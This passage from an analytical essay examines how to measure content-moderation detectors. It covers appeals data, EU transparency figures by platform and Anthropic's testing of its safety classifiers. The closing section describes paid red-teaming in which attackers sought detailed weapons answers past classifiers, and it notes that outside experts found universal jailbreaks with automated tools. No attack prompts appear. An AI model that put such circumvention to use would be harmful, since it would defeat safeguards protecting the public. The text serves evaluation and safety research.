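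Changes in labelling can look like changes in what people post. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09–0.11%, up from 0.06–0.07%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and review procedures, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta could test this explanation by having its current reviewers relabel some of last year's samples.

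### Appeals and incidents

Later events, such as user appeals, seem to provide labels without extra annotation. In the EU, users can appeal against online platforms' moderation decisions. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed through their own procedures. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* gives a reversal rate of 52% for disputes that went on to independent bodies.

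Neither number is an error rate for moderation as a whole. Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that many people never appeal a wrong decision, and that some people and groups are more likely to appeal than others. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the precision of its removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. A precision of 90% can coexist with a 30% reversal rate if users appeal wrong removals about four times as often as correct ones.

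Changes in the number of successful appeals can still be a useful warning. Davy reports that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that at least some of the extra removals were mistakes.

Appeals can reveal some misses on public platforms, where other users see what the detector let through. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists "potentially violating content which has been left up" among the disputes this independent body accepts. But somebody has to notice the content and object to it. In a private conversation with a chatbot, the customer is the only witness and may not realise that the advice was harmful, or may never connect an injury with the chatbot. A customer who wanted a forbidden answer has no reason to report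 getting it.

Counting every unflagged conversation without a complaint as compliant would therefore overstate the detector's sensitivity. If customers complained about 2 of the 40 misses, sensitivity would appear to be 160 of 162, or 99%. Medical researchers call it *differential verification* when positive and negative cases get different tests. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that this makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high when the test for negative cases is the weaker one. In its example, 74 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal lung scans never had the definitive test for a blood clot, and the researchers relied on later follow-up instead.

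Incident reports are better for discovering kinds of misses than for counting them. After a single report of a dangerous dose that the detector missed, the company can search for similar conversations. If the detector only flags conversations and doesn't block them, the company can also estimate the detector's recall from the share of reported violations that the detector had flagged. This is capture–recapture with customers as the second detector, and the estimate will probably be too high if customers mostly report blatant violations, which are also easier to detect.

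### What platforms report

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing Content Moderation "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argued for interpreting this as precision and recall (sensitivity), because literal accuracy means little when violations are rare. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) now requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". Platforms can choose their method but must describe it. Taken literally, the requirement is unworkable for recall, because the violations that a detector misses are not among the content it removes.

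Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first reports in the new format, which cover the second half of 2025. The table gives the platforms' own figures. The last column is calculated from the other three, since for any single set of cases

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

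| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–10% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | 59% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
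| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

The platforms evidently measured different things. Facebook's figures fit a set of cases in which violations are rare, as they presumably are among all posts. TikTok's figures imply a set made up almost entirely of violations, so they can't come from a random sample of posts. Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy can't all come from the same set of cases, because its precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least 88%, which is higher than the accuracy it reported.

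TikTok's recall may not count undiscovered violations as misses. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok's automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, the same figure as the recall in the table. If the two figures are the same quantity, TikTok divided its automated removals by all the violations it had found by any method, which leaves out violations nobody found.

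YouTube's figures for user content show why accuracy should be reported with the other two measures. Its automated systems caught about one violation in 670, yet their accuracy was 98.9%, about the same as that of a system that never removes anything. The low recall may reflect how YouTube defines automated removal more than how well its detectors work. YouTube looks far worse than TikTok, but it may only have used a more demanding definition of recall.

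Platforms could measure misses properly by sampling their own content and having people judge it. Davy compares them with crime researchers, who can't do this and need surveys to estimate the "dark figure" of unreported crime. In its regulation, the Commission also asks for a measure of exposure, such as the share of all views that go to violating content. Since people can view only what moderation hasn't yet removed, this comes closer to counting misses than some of the recall figures do.

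### How Anthropic tested its classifiers

Counting missed violations is harder for AI companies when the violations are extremely rare. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier misses dangerous help with weapons in fewer than one conversation in a million, reviewers would have to read about three million randomly chosen unflagged conversations and find no misses.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore measured false alarms and misses in different ways. To measure false alarms, they ran their final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, where it flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the system wrongly flagged at most one query in 2,000.

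To find misses, the researchers paid people to attack the system by trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about dangerous weapons. An LLM graded whether the answers were detailed enough, and the researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack succeeded on more than five questions. Attackers found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the preceding design.

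Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final system is the most robust they tested, but one vulnerability is too few to support this ranking. At the preceding design's rate, attackers would have found an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 48% of the time. The number of vulnerabilities per attempt also isn't a miss rate, because it depends on the attackers' skill and on how often they repeat failed approaches.

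The researchers also ran classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks. The comparison is fair because each classifier sees the same cases, but stored attacks can't adapt to a new classifier as a determined person would. Even live attackers may not be determined or skilled enough to find the attacks that work. Nobody in the paid programme found an attack on the preceding design that worked on all eight questions at close to full detail. Experts outside the programme did find attacks that worked universally, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.
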